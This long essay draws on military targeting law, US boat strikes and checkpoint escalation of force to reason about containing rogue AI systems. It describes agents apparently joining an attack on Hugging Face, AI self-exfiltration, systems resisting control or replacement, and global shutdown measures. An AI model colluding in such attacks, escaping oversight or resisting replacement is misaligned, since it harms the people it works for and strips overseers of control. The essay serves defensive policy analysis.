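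Some lawyers consider terrorists civilians who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A man who plants a bomb on Monday would regain his protection when he goes back to his farm on Tuesday. But Maxwell argues that a pattern of conduct should be able to overcome the presumption that a person is a civilian. The state could then attack him at any time, as it could a soldier.

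Maxwell discusses Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric in Yemen whom the Obama administration had acknowledged targeting. Al-Awlaki had encouraged attacks on Americans, but US officials also said that he was now acting for al-Qaeda's branch in the Arabian Peninsula and supporting its attacks. They evidently thought they needed to show that he had a role in the group as well as sympathy for it.

### Who counts as a member

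An armed group may have cooks, bookkeepers and drivers as well as fighters. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts as members only those whose continuing function is to take a direct part in the fighting. The United States uses a broader test, under which people in supporting jobs may also be members.

Just Security's *Operation Southern Spear* uses Hamas as an example of an organisation that is only partly military. Hamas governed Gaza, but only its armed wing, the al-Qassam Brigades, was an armed group in the legal sense. Israel could therefore target members of the brigades because of their status, but could not target every Hamas official on that basis.

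The article also describes how the experts behind the Red Cross guidance classified a civilian lorry driver carrying ammunition. If he delivers it to troops firing at the front, he is almost certainly taking a direct part in the fighting. If he drives it from a factory to a port, he is not, because the journey is too remote from any particular attack. The lorry is a lawful target in both cases, but if it is heading to the port, the attacker must count the driver's likely death as civilian harm. The Pentagon applied similar reasoning to drivers who took the Islamic State's oil to market, and concluded that they were civilians.

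### Judging people by a pattern

During the drone campaign in Pakistan, American officials used the term "signature strikes" for attacks on people they could not name but whose behaviour resembled that of militants. The problem with these strikes is that innocent people may behave the same way. The missing name is not itself the problem, since infantry rarely know the names of the people they shoot at.

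Suppose 100,000 men live in a district and 200 of them are fighters. Analysts look for men who travel armed between villages at night, which 80 per cent of the fighters do and one in 200 of the other men do. They will find 160 fighters and 499 others, so about three in four of the men they find are not fighters. Repeated visits to a known bomb store would be much better evidence, because almost nobody but a fighter has a reason to go there.

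### The boat strikes

The US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific are the current test of how far status can justify killing. The first, on 2 September 2025, killed 11 people on a boat that President Trump linked to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The latest, on 30 November 2026, killed six. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* counts at least 246 deaths in total. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) calls the latest strike the 73rd the military has disclosed, and cites the news agency UPI's count of at least 249 deaths.

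The military said that "confirmed intelligence" showed the latest boat was trafficking drugs, but it released no evidence. The order behind the campaign is secret, but the Washington Post has reported part of its contents, according to the online foreign policy magazine Responsible Statecraft. The order requires only reasonable certainty that the adult males on board belong to or are affiliated with a designated terrorist organisation, not positive identification of any individual. Senator Tim Kaine has disclosed that the people choosing targets use three criteria, none of which is evidence of drugs on the boat.

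Representative Sara Jacobs told The Intercept (2025) that Pentagon officials said they did not need to positively identify the people on a boat. She said they needed only to "prove a connection" to one of the gangs, according to The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*. Seven government officials told The Intercept that the military admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing.

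The Independent's *Admiral tells lawmakers that all 11 people on alleged drug boat* relays an NBC News report that gives a contrary account of the first strike. Admiral Frank Bradley, who was in charge of the strike, reportedly told lawmakers that intelligence officials had confirmed the identities of all 11 people on board and that all of them were on an approved list of targets. Both accounts could be true, because an order that sets a minimum does not stop planners from finding out more, and Bradley was describing only one boat.

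Soldiers can positively identify someone without knowing their name, so a strike is not unlawful merely because the names of the people on board are unknown. The bigger difficulty is the word "affiliated". Isacson and Walsh, in *Killing Spree*, a report for the advocacy group WOLA, warn that it could include people a few steps removed from any gang. They think some or most of the dead were probably passengers, migrants, trafficking victims, fishermen or poor, low-level couriers. Their evidence is incomplete, partly because many families cannot safely speak.

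A missile kills everyone on a boat, so the finding has to be right for each person. Suppose analysts are 90 per cent sure that each of three men is a member or affiliate of the group, and the chance of error about each man is independent of the others. The chance that all three are members or affiliates is then about 73 per cent, so about one such boat in four would carry at least one man who is neither.

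Captured survivors could provide a check, but by Isacson and Walsh's count, US forces had hit 67 boats by 14 July 2026 and recovered only three survivors. All three went free without charge. This is weak evidence that they were innocent, because prosecutors may have wanted to avoid revealing intelligence in court.

Two people who survived the first explosion on 2 September 2025 died in a second strike. If the law of armed conflict applied and they were shipwrecked, they would have been protected even as members of an enemy force. The Defense Department and several Republicans in Congress have argued that the two may still have been in the fight.

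### The legal argument over the boats

The Trump administration claims that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels. If so, US forces may attack members of the cartels' armed groups because of their status, without showing that a boat's crew is about to hurt anyone. The Justice Department set out the legal case in a secret opinion dated 5 September 2025, three days after the first strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* reports that the opinion mainly argues that the conflict falls short of a war that would need approval from Congress. The Intercept (2025) reports that the opinion comes with a list of targeted groups and claims immunity from prosecution for the personnel involved.

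Supporters add that the smugglers do intend harm. Charles Dunlap, a former senior Air Force lawyer, told the magazine that cocaine traffickers want to create addicts. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that ordinary policing does not deter cartels because they expect to lose about 2 per cent of their cargo to seizures.

Just Security's article disputes every step of the legal argument. An armed conflict of this kind requires sustained fighting between two sides and an enemy organised to fight by military means. Here only the United States has used military force. Some of the groups, such as the ELN in Colombia, are organised to fight, but they have not been fighting the United States. Without an armed conflict, human rights law applies, which allows intentional lethal force only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Human Rights Watch (2025) also concludes that human rights law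 governs the strikes.

The article argues that the crews would not be lawful targets even if there were a war. Most of the cartels are not armed groups in the legal sense, so belonging to one does not make someone a lawful target. Carrying drugs to unknown buyers also does not count as taking a direct part in fighting, since it is even more remote from combat than driving ammunition to a port.

The critics have the better argument. Dunlap may be right about what traffickers want, but many crimes cause terrible harm without being acts of war. If selling a harmful product were enough to start an armed conflict, a government could treat almost any criminal gang as an enemy army by putting it on a list. Rubio's point is about whether the strikes work, and Isacson and Walsh find that they have had little or no effect on the cocaine trade.

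The US Coast Guard has also shown an alternative. It hails suspected boats, fires warning shots and, if necessary, has marksmen disable the engines. Isacson and Walsh quote a former Coast Guard commander and a former naval officer, who say that more than 1,000 vessels have been stopped this way without deliberate loss of life. The crews can then explain who they are, and courts can test the evidence.

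Survivors and relatives have filed two lawsuits. Rios, in *Ecuadorian fishermen sue US over mysterious boat strike*, reports a crew's claim that drones sank their boat off the Galápagos Islands in March 2026, hours after the Ecuadorian navy had inspected it and cleared them. The Defense Department has denied involvement, and the attack is not among those the US has acknowledged. If the crew's account is right, a call to the Ecuadorian navy might have prevented the attack.

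### Could an AI model be declared hostile?

Applying status rules to AI is an inference, because no military rule covers it. Antivirus software uses something like a status rule when it blocks a file whose digital fingerprint matches a known virus, whatever that copy is doing. This causes little trouble because viruses have no lawful users.

There is a reasonable argument for treating an AI model in the same way. All copies of a model run on the same weights, which largely determine how it responds. Copies with the same instructions, tools and information will therefore tend to behave alike, whereas recruits in the same army may behave very differently under pressure. A provider that has seen enough copies go rogue might reasonably stop the others before they do anything wrong. Anyone who holds the file can also easily check which model it is, since a file's fingerprint is a more reliable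 identifier than a uniform seen from a distance.

The attack on Hugging Face supports only part of this argument. About 700 of some 1,200 agents (58 per cent) joined in. That proportion is alarming and would have justified stopping all the agents in that test without checking them individually. But about 500 did not join, although they were on the same message network.

The 58 per cent is not a fixed property of the model, and in a different setting the proportion might be close to zero. The agents may not all have run on identical weights, because OpenAI's response covered a family of models. Some of those that stayed out may have missed the messages about the attack or had nothing to gain from it. The 700 that joined had been exchanging messages, so they were not independent examples of the model's behaviour.

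Suppose 100,000 copies of a model are working for customers. A hundred of them are in a setting like the July test, with hacking tools, impossible tasks and a shared message board, and the rest are harmless. At the July rate, 58 of the hundred would join an attack. Stopping all hundred would interrupt 42 harmless copies, which is worthwhile if a rogue copy does at least three-quarters as much harm as a wrongful interruption. Stopping all 100,000 would interrupt 99,942 harmless copies to catch the same 58, which is worthwhile only if a rogue copy does more than 1,700 times as much harm as a wrongful interruption. A rogue copy might do that much harm, but a provider that can find the hundred has no reason to stop the rest.

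Shared weights are a reason to suspect copies in similar circumstances, much as membership of Hamas's armed wing mattered more than membership of Hamas. For example, a provider declaring a model hostile could limit the declaration to copies that have hacking tools and a way to message other agents.

Stopping every copy makes more sense if nobody can work out which circumstances are dangerous, or if copies on unrelated accounts all misbehave at once.

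Stolen weights are an even clearer case, because if a developer has never released a model, any copy running outside the machines the developer has approved is unauthorised. Defenders could stop that copy without watching what it does, and no lawful customer would be using it. Running outside approved machines is probably the closest AI equivalent to wearing an enemy uniform. This test would not work for openly downloadable models, because anyone may run them.

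### Variants of a model

Deciding which models a declaration covers could be as hard as deciding who belongs to an armed group. A customer may give a model a little extra training, which changes its fingerprint but perhaps not much of its behaviour. Developers also make compressed versions of models and train smaller models on the answers of larger ones. A declaration limited to one fingerprint would not cover any of these, just as OpenAI missed another version of its model in July.

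The opposite mistake would be to cover every "related" model. That word could become as vague as "affiliated", leaving people unsure whether it includes models that share only some training data. It would be better to list each version and give the evidence for including it. The list will sometimes be incomplete, but people can correct it.

Victims of an attack may not be able to use the list. Hugging Face's staff could not tell which model they were facing, so a declaration would mainly help the developers and cloud providers who hold the weights.

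### What lawful users would lose

A class-wide shutdown would affect every customer at once. A pharmacy might lose the software that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and its staff may never have known which model the software used. Some customers could go back to working by hand. Others would rush to switch to models they had never tested, and some of those models would make mistakes. Defenders could also lose tools, as Hugging Face did when commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack.

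A rule based on status would also be open to abuse. By making a model misbehave on 20 accounts, a criminal could deprive a hospital, a bank and thousands of other customers of the model without attacking any of them. A competitor might be tempted to do the same. Under a rule based on conduct, the provider would close only the 20 accounts.

Providers can often avoid this by restricting all copies of the model instead of stopping them. If a provider switched off internet access and the ability to run programs, a hospital could still use the model to summarise notes. Customers who depend on those functions would still lose out, but a mistake would do much less harm, so the provider could act on weaker evidence.

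### Ending a declaration

Soldiers can keep following an order after the reason for it has ended. When rules of engagement change, the army's handbook suggests printing the new pocket cards in a different colour and destroying the old ones, or dating every card. The same problem would arise with AI on a larger scale. Once a provider declares a model hostile, other companies may copy the model's name into their own lists of blocked software, and some will never check whether the declaration still applies.

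A declaration should therefore expire on a set date unless somebody renews it with current evidence. It should also name the person who can lift it early and state what would persuade them to do so. For example, the developer could change whatever seemed to cause the problem, run the model again in the circumstances where it misbehaved, and let outside experts examine the results.

Defenders should keep the weights, at least until they understand what happened. A copy with no network connection and no running process is much like a wounded soldier who can no longer fight, so deleting it would add little protection. Deletion would also prevent defenders from repeating the experiment or restoring the service. Deleting a stolen copy doesn't have this drawback, because the developer still has the original.

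It would be safer to restore the model in stages, starting with customers who need only text and returning internet access last. OpenAI's quick restart in July let its agents back onto the internet.

Customers and the developer also cannot challenge a declaration they don't know about. The list of groups in the boat campaign is secret, so a fisherman cannot find out whether his employer is on it. Governments and companies may have good reasons to hide how they detect rogue systems, but they can publish a model's name, the scope of the restriction and its expiry date without revealing their detection methods.

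## Warnings, graduated force and harm to bystanders

Soldiers at a checkpoint usually have options between ignoring a car and shooting its driver. They can put up signs, shine a light or block the road, and take stronger measures if the car keeps coming. Armies call this escalation of force. It gives innocent drivers several chances to stop and gives soldiers time to work out who they are dealing with. A provider that suspects an AI system has gone rogue could act similarly, starting with measures it can easily undo. Some of the most severe measures would do so much damage that even complete certainty that the system was rogue would not justify them.

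### At the checkpoint

Before any car arrives, soldiers set out signs, cones and concrete blocks so that every driver has to slow down and weave. A car covers 100 metres in about seven seconds at 50 kilometres an hour, but takes 24 seconds if the blocks hold it to 15. The extra time protects the soldiers, and so does the distance if a bomb goes off among the blocks. The layout also helps soldiers judge a driver's intent, since few ordinary drivers would crash through a row of cones.

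If a car doesn't slow down, a soldier may shout, wave a flag or point a light or laser at it. A warning shot may follow, then shots at the tyres or engine, and finally shots at the driver. The soldier learns something from the early signals because most innocent drivers respond to them. The soldier learns much less from shots at the engine, which are meant to stop the car whoever is driving and can also kill a passenger.

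The Marine Corps groups its non-lethal measures under six verbs (assess, warn, move, deny, suppress and disable), according to DSIAC's *USMC*, a notice from a US defence information centre. Commanders can combine these measures with one another and with lethal force, so a patrol does not have to use them in order.

Further warnings help to sort the drivers in the earlier example, where one car in 5,000 carries a bomb and about 50 innocent drivers ignore the first warning. Suppose a spotlight gets the attention of 40 of those 50, and a warning shot stops another five. Six cars have now ignored every warning, and five of them have innocent drivers. The chance that each remaining car carries a bomb is now one in six, up from one in 5,000, but a soldier who fires will still usually kill the wrong person. A steel barrier would stop all six cars, whatever the drivers saw or understood.

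### How well the warnings worked

Warnings are often clearer to the soldiers giving them than to the drivers receiving them. A raised fist means "halt" to an American infantryman, but a civilian has no reason to know that. A spotlight can hide the soldiers behind it. A driver who hears a shot may think he is under attack and accelerate, which looks to the soldiers like an attack on them.

On the night of 4 March 2005, American soldiers at a temporary roadblock near Baghdad airport fired on a car carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whom kidnappers had just released, and killed Nicola Calipari, the Italian intelligence officer escorting her. American investigators cleared the soldiers, who said they had used a light and warning shots before firing at the car. Italian investigators objected that no signs had told drivers about the roadblock. The disagreement was partly about whether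 a signal counts as a warning if the driver could not have understood it.

Checkpoint deaths in Afghanistan fell after commanders introduced new procedures, which suggests that better procedures save lives, though the figures do not show which changes helped. The benefit to soldiers is even harder to measure, because nobody can count the bombers who saw the warning signs and turned back.

### The rules abroad and at home

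Under the standing rules of 2005, US forces abroad "should" warn people who threaten them, and give them an opportunity to withdraw, when time and circumstances permit. The rules encourage this but do not require it, so a soldier who sees hostile intent and fires without warning has not necessarily broken them. The US Army's legal handbook, *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), notes that commanders may issue rules to reinforce principles such as minimising injury to civilians, so a commander could make the checkpoint sequence compulsory.

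The same 2005 document contains separate rules for the use of force inside the United States. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Arming of Law Enforcement and Security Personnel and the Use of Force* (2011), an order covering guards and military police, cites that document. Inside the country, force is normally a last resort. Troops should use the minimum necessary, and may use deadly force only when lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be used.

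*Continuum of Force*, a page from a US Navy training manual, describes graduated force for a sentry, who "shall" use the minimum force needed to make an aggressor comply. On one of its two ladders of force, the sentry starts with a professional presence, then speaks, restrains or detains the person, uses techniques to compel compliance, uses intermediate force and finally uses lethal force. Sentries may also use deadly force to arrest someone if it reasonably appears necessary and there is probable cause to believe the person has committed a serious offence.

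Army instructions for guards require an order to halt before firing and prohibit warning shots, which are a normal step in escalating force abroad. Inside the United States, a warning shot will probably land near people the guard is supposed to protect. For the same reason, a step meant only to warn a suspect AI system should not put other customers at risk.

The domestic rules are the closer model for acting on commercial computers. Most of the people who depend on a data centre are customers with a right to its services, and the provider must keep dealing with them. They can complain or sue, and a court may examine the evidence. A provider also has more time and control than a patrol in a hostile town, because it owns the machines and can restrict an agent without touching anyone else's property. Neither set of rules legally applies to the provider, whose authority comes mainly from its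 contracts. Those contracts could include a similar commitment to use the least disruptive measure that would work.

The domestic rules also list some things that guards may protect with deadly force, such as weapons whose theft would endanger national security. A provider could similarly list in advance the few places, such as the control systems of a chemical plant, where staff may stop a suspect agent immediately and investigate afterward.

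### Query, slow, isolate, preserve, shut down

A sequence for AI systems might have five steps. For each step, the table shows whether the provider can reverse it, how much it harms innocent users and what it reveals. The sequence is an inference from the checkpoint example, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | What the provider does | Can it reverse the step? | Cost to an innocent user | What it may learn |
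|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Asks the account holder whether the work is authorised | Yes | A few minutes | Whether a responsible person knows about the work |
| Slow | Limits computing power, requests and new copies | Yes, apart from the lost time | Late work | Whether the agent looks for capacity elsewhere |
| Isolate | Blocks outside connections | Yes, apart from missed transactions | Tasks that need the internet fail | What the agent tries to reach |
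| Preserve | Copies memory, files and logs to storage the agent cannot alter | Mostly, by deleting the copy | Some loss of privacy, perhaps a short pause | What the agent was doing, even if it later deletes its own records |
| Shut down | Stops the agent and cancels its access keys | Usually, if a saved copy exists | Everything the agent was doing stops | Whether the suspicious activity continues elsewhere |

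Queries help most when there are many false alarms. The monitoring tool in the earlier example raised 10,098 alarms, of which only 99 were real. Suppose the provider automatically asks every flagged customer to confirm the work. If 9,000 of the 9,999 innocent customers confirm, and nine of the 99 with a rogue system also confirm without checking properly, 1,089 alarms remain. About 8 per cent of these are real, up from 1 per cent. Checking each one for an hour would take one person about half a year, instead of five people a whole year. The nine careless confirmations are a reason to let an answer lower suspicion but not end the inquiry. The agent's own answer is much weaker evidence, because a rogue system can lie and an ordinary one can be mistaken about its instructions.

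Slowing an agent gives investigators more time only if the harm depends on speed. An agent guessing passwords will probably find them more slowly at a tenth of its usual rate, but an agent about to send one damaging email needs hardly any computing power, so the provider would have to isolate it.

Like the steel barrier, isolation works whether or not its target understands what is happening. The provider can also learn more from isolating an agent than from warning it. If the freight firm's agent from the earlier example keeps trying to reach a lorry company's booking page, the cause is probably an automatic retry. If it tries to reach servers it secretly rented, the provider has a good reason to escalate.

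The provider should preserve the evidence before it shuts an agent down, because switching off a machine erases its working memory. Copying the memory may take only minutes, but the copy could include patient records or trade secrets, so the provider should restrict who can read it and set a date for deleting it. If the agent is doing serious harm, the provider may have to stop it at once and lose some evidence.

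Deciding when to reverse a step can be harder than deciding to take it. In Gruetzemacher's framework, the timing depends on the type of incident. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading after a sharp fall or shut down a nuclear reactor, interrupt a process that is moving too quickly, and people can soon reset them. Against a system that is resisting control, he would keep each measure in place until investigators had verified that relaxing it was safe. In either case, computers should first come back online in a restricted "safe mode" for checks.

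Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to disconnect by default if they malfunction. This suits a stock exchange, where a pause costs money. It could be dangerous in a hospital where an AI system adjusts drug doses, because the safe default there might be to keep the system running without outside connections until a nurse can take over. Designers therefore have to ask the people who depend on a system what should happen when its circuit breaker trips.

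### Should a defender give warning?

One objection to graduated measures is that they help an adversary prepare. A bomber who sees a laser on the road learns that soldiers have noticed him, but he usually has only seconds to act on that. In the same time, a rogue AI system could delete its logs or copy itself to a machine the provider doesn't control.

The provider can avoid much of this problem by choosing whom to warn. Additional Protocol I requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. The warning is meant to let people who might get hurt get out of the way. A provider can telephone the freight firm's manager without notifying the agent. If the agent can read the manager's email, the provider should warn the manager another way.

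It can also change the order. A provider could quietly save a copy of the logs before contacting anyone, since this does an innocent customer very little harm. Whether to isolate the agent before making contact depends on how likely it is to be rogue. Suppose that isolating an innocent agent does 4 units of harm. A rogue agent that notices the query has an even chance of escaping, and an escape does 40 units of harm. If the agent is 10 per cent likely to be rogue, the expected harm is 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 from asking first and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from isolating first. At 20 per cent, it is 4 from asking first and 3.2 from isolating first. Isolating first does less expected harm once the probability is above about 17 per cent.

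These numbers are invented, but they show why a fixed sequence would be a mistake. Gruetzemacher describes a narrow "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system has just begun to operate independently but still relies on computers that people can identify. A provider that suspects a system is in that window should isolate it before doing anything else. For an ordinary customer's misbehaving booking agent, an automatic message is enough.

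### Deterring a machine

Another objection is that warnings work because people fear what comes next, and a rogue AI may not. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that a powerful rogue AI would have different motives from the human opponents defence planners are used to and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". It also points out that deterrence depends on attribution, because an aggressor who doesn't expect to be caught has little to fear.

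Gruetzemacher is more optimistic. He argues that a system deciding whether to seize control would find planning harder if it expected people to shut down the infrastructure it needs and knew they could withstand the consequences. This kind of deterrence works by making success unlikely, so the system need not fear punishment, but it must plan ahead, have accurate information about human defences and prefer waiting to failing. Gruetzemacher accepts that the argument covers only systems that intentionally resist control. He also suggests that a system that knows its developer will soon replace it may take significant risks, which would weaken the deterrent when defenders need it most.

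There is little evidence either way, so it would be unwise to rely on deterrence, but most of the five steps don't depend on it. A blocked connection stops an agent whether or not it has any idea of its own future. The objection is a bigger problem for treating ignored warnings as evidence, since an agent may never have processed the warning.

### When certainty is not enough

The threshold rule for acting under uncertainty included the harm of stopping an innocent suspect. Some measures also harm other people when the suspect is guilty. If a provider cuts power to a data centre to stop a rogue system, a hospital with records on another machine there temporarily loses access to them, even if investigators identified the rogue system correctly.

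With *p*, *H* and *L* as before, let *B* be the harm to bystanders, which happens whether or not the suspect is rogue. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H* + *B*, which rearranges to:

*p* > (*H* + *B*) / (*H* + *L*)

With *H* = 20, *L* = 80 and no harm to bystanders (*B* = 0), the threshold is 20 per cent. It rises to 50 per cent if bystanders would suffer 30 units of harm, and to 110 per cent, which no amount of evidence can reach, if they would suffer 90. Whenever *B* is larger than *L*, better identification does not help, and the provider has to find a less harmful measure or one more likely to work.

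The proportionality rule in the law of armed conflict has a similar effect, since it can forbid an attack even on a target that officers have identified with certainty. The rule is looser than the formula because it forbids an attack only when the harm would be excessive.

Gruetzemacher applies a form of proportionality to containment. His mildest class of measures disrupts at most a single data centre. The next restricts infrastructure such as cloud regions and networks. The most severe shuts down critical infrastructure, including power, and would probably affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical supplies. He proposes that the threshold for using each class should roughly match the damage that class would cause.

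The principle is sensible, but his version refers to the damage an incident has done, when it should refer to the damage the measure would prevent. A blackout is not justified after an incident has finished, however terrible the damage, but a drastic measure may be justified against an incident that has done little so far if it is about to get much worse and the measure would stop it. His threshold also leaves out the chance that the measure will fail, and that chance is the main problem with the most extreme proposals.

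### Hunter-killer AI, internet shutdown and electromagnetic pulse

In his November 2025 paper, Vermeer assumes that authorities have already identified a rogue AI and determined that it is likely to cause a catastrophe soon, and that it has spread around the world or is likely to. He examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach.

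Hunter-killer AI would be software that spreads from computer to computer to find a rogue system and remove it. It would need to break into machines, defeat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control. Vermeer doubts it could do all of this, because limits strict enough to keep it under control might leave it too weak to win. Its one clear advantage would be that its makers could run it on whole data centres while the rogue system scavenged for computing power. A variant he calls digital vermin would multiply on infected machines and use up the computing power the rogue system needs.

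Both would run on other people's computers. The vermin works by using up computing power, so it would presumably slow down a hospital's machines as readily as a criminal's. Vermeer treats a kill switch for the vermin as optional, partly because the rogue system might find and use it. The makers could therefore end up with a second piece of software that nobody can stop. He still considers such tools more likely to work than the other two options, though they remain highly speculative.

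A global internet shutdown would aim to prevent the rogue system from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Large network companies could withdraw the announcements that tell the rest of the internet how to reach them. The United States would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- The operators of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could switch off its 13 root servers. Nine of the 12 operators have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the directory would keep many names working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
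- Workers could disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the landing points of undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Shutting down the internet would cause severe damage, because people depend on it for payments, public safety, traffic control and industrial machinery. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the rogue system. Defenders would still have to remove it, and organise that work without the internet. A shutdown might therefore hamper the defenders more than it hampers the rogue system.

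The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear warhead produces when it explodes in space. It induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics on the ground. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts across an antenna one centimetre long, enough to damage small components.

The pulse is near its peak strength over only a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce more than three-quarters of peak strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover. Buildings also weaken the pulse, by about tenfold if they are windowless with metal siding, and large data centres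 may be among the better protected. Long power lines are much more exposed. The pulse might therefore ruin the electricity supply of millions of homes and leave many of the computers it was aimed at intact, though a lasting blackout would eventually affect those too.

Other countries would also have no quick way to tell the explosions from the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer warns that nuclear-armed states, including partners of the United States, might retaliate in kind.

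He suggests that these options could be layered, with the pulse as a last resort. Although he assumes the AI has already been identified as rogue, he doubts that even all of them together would be enough. In terms of the formula, *B* is enormous, and *L* is smaller than the size of the threat suggests because each measure would probably fail to remove the threat. Certainty that a rogue AI is dangerous does not change either number. Before using a pulse, authorities would also need to know that it would damage the AI more than people's ability to resist it. A system with backups or shielded robots might recover sooner than a country without electricity.

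Better identification usually makes such global measures less necessary. Vermeer thinks other responses, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region, would probably be better where specific targets can be found. Global measures are most tempting when nobody knows where the system is, but it would also be hard to check then whether they had worked.

### Making containment less harmful

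Reducing harm to bystanders makes containment easier to justify. Gruetzemacher calls this resilience to containment measures. He recommends preparing food, medicine and backup power so that people could live through an emergency shutdown. He thinks leaders who expect manageable harm will be more willing to order a shutdown when they need to. Researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but he says no state has acted on their work.

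He also proposes protecting shutdown mechanisms. Large power stations, for example, would keep a physical emergency stop that people control and no network attack can disable. Restarting would require two people to prove who they are in person.

These preparations have drawbacks. If bystanders in the earlier example would suffer 10 units of harm instead of 30, the threshold falls from 50 per cent to 30 per cent, and a nervous government would have grounds to cut the power more often. Some of those cuts would be mistakes, and although each mistake would do less harm than it does now, that might not reassure people living with repeated blackouts. An emergency stop would also be a target for saboteurs, so it would need guards.

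Vermeer bases his case for preparation on cooperation. He limited his study to what one country could do quickly because a crisis would leave no time to negotiate. Governments and companies that had agreed on plans beforehand could coordinate local responses, which would spare most people a global shutdown. Much of this is ordinary emergency planning. A hospital that spent one day a year without outside connections would learn which of its machines stop working without them. It would also need to know this for a storm or a cut cable.

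## How the standards loosen under threat

Fear of an attack can lower the threshold for acting, just as better preparation does, but it doesn't reduce the harm a mistake would do. After losses, soldiers tend to fire sooner, and governments often loosen the rules to allow this. Sometimes they are right to, because the old rules made troops wait too long.

### Six ways to loosen a standard

An army can keep the words "reasonable certainty" in its orders and still fire much more readily than it did a year earlier. At least six changes can cause this.

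| What changes | Example | Why mistakes become more likely |
|---|---|---|
| The required certainty falls | Planners need reasonable instead of near certainty that the target is present | They act on weaker evidence |
| "Imminent" covers more | Watching a base counts as threatening it | Conduct that used to justify a closer look now justifies force |
| Target categories widen | A policy aimed at a group's leaders extends to any member | People with slight links to the group qualify |
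| Approval moves to lower ranks | A regional commander decides instead of the president | Fewer people have a chance to object |
| An attack becomes self-defence | Officials justify a strike on a training camp as protecting allied troops | The stricter rules for planned attacks no longer apply |
| Fewer people check | A headquarters loses the staff who look for civilians near a target | Errors that somebody would have caught survive |

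The Pentagon's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on defending American bases against drones, combines two of these changes. It counts unauthorised surveillance as a "threat" and lets more officials decide which sites qualify for protection. A drone photographing a base's fence is not about to attack it, but somebody may be using the pictures to plan an attack. This broader definition is easier to defend for drones than for people, because bringing down a hobbyist's drone usually destroys only property.

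Commanders can also loosen rules openly. Just Security explains that detailed rules of engagement usually come from a regional headquarters such as Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and that they include procedures for commanders at every level to request additional authority. These requests leave a record and a senior officer can refuse them, whereas a broader reading of "imminent" or a shortage of reviewers may leave no trace in the orders.

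### The Stark and the Vincennes

On 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the frigate USS *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf. Its crew tracked an approaching Iraqi jet and asked its pilot by radio to identify himself, but the captain did not fire. Iraqi aircraft often flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and the United States was not in conflict with Iraq. The jet fired two missiles, which killed 37 sailors. Iraq said its pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian ship. The crew had correctly identified the jet as Iraqi but misjudged what its pilot would do.

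According to a U.S. Naval Institute article written soon after these events, the attack led directly to revised rules that clarified Gulf commanders' authority to act when another force showed hostile intent. Senior officers stressed that ships did not have to wait for the first shot and that captains had an unambiguous responsibility to protect their crews. In September 1987 the United States also reissued its notices warning pilots and mariners about the precautions its ships were taking, but few airlines changed their routes.

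On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. American crews had reason to expect an attack from there. Iran had moved F-14 fighters to the airport, another cruiser had warned one away the day before, and intelligence officers had predicted an unusual assault around the Fourth of July. Seven minutes after takeoff, the *Vincennes* shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

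The cruiser's computer system had recorded the sensor data, so investigators could compare it with what the crew had told the captain, Will Rogers.

| | What the ship's equipment recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | The aircraft climbed steadily | It was descending towards the ship |
| Identity code | The aircraft was sending a civilian code | It had sent a code that Iranian F-14s used |
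| Likely type | An airliner on a commercial route | An attacking F-14 |

A ship can send a radio query to an aircraft, whose transponder replies with a code. The sailor responsible for identification misused a control on his console and received a reply from an Iranian air force plane still on the runway, which the crew attributed to the airliner. The officer who coordinated information about aircraft then became convinced that an F-14 was attacking. The official investigation concluded that he had unconsciously distorted the reports "to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario".

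The airliner's take-off time and heading were also unusual. The investigators found that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he had, the little time available and his belief that his ship and a nearby frigate were in danger. They thought Iran shared the responsibility because it had let an airliner fly fairly low near a battle that had been going on for hours.

### How far to blame the new rules

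The revised rules probably did little direct harm. American ships already had authority to fire first in self-defence, and the investigation of the attack on the *Stark* had found the earlier rules sufficient. A captain who believed an F-14 was diving at his ship could have fired under either version.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old rules required a captain to be 80 per cent sure of an attack before firing and the new ones only 50 per cent. With accurate reports, Rogers might have put the chance at 10 per cent and held fire under either set of rules. The reports he received might have raised his estimate to 90 per cent, in which case both sets would have allowed him to shoot. The revision would have changed his decision only if his estimate had fallen between 50 and 80 per cent.

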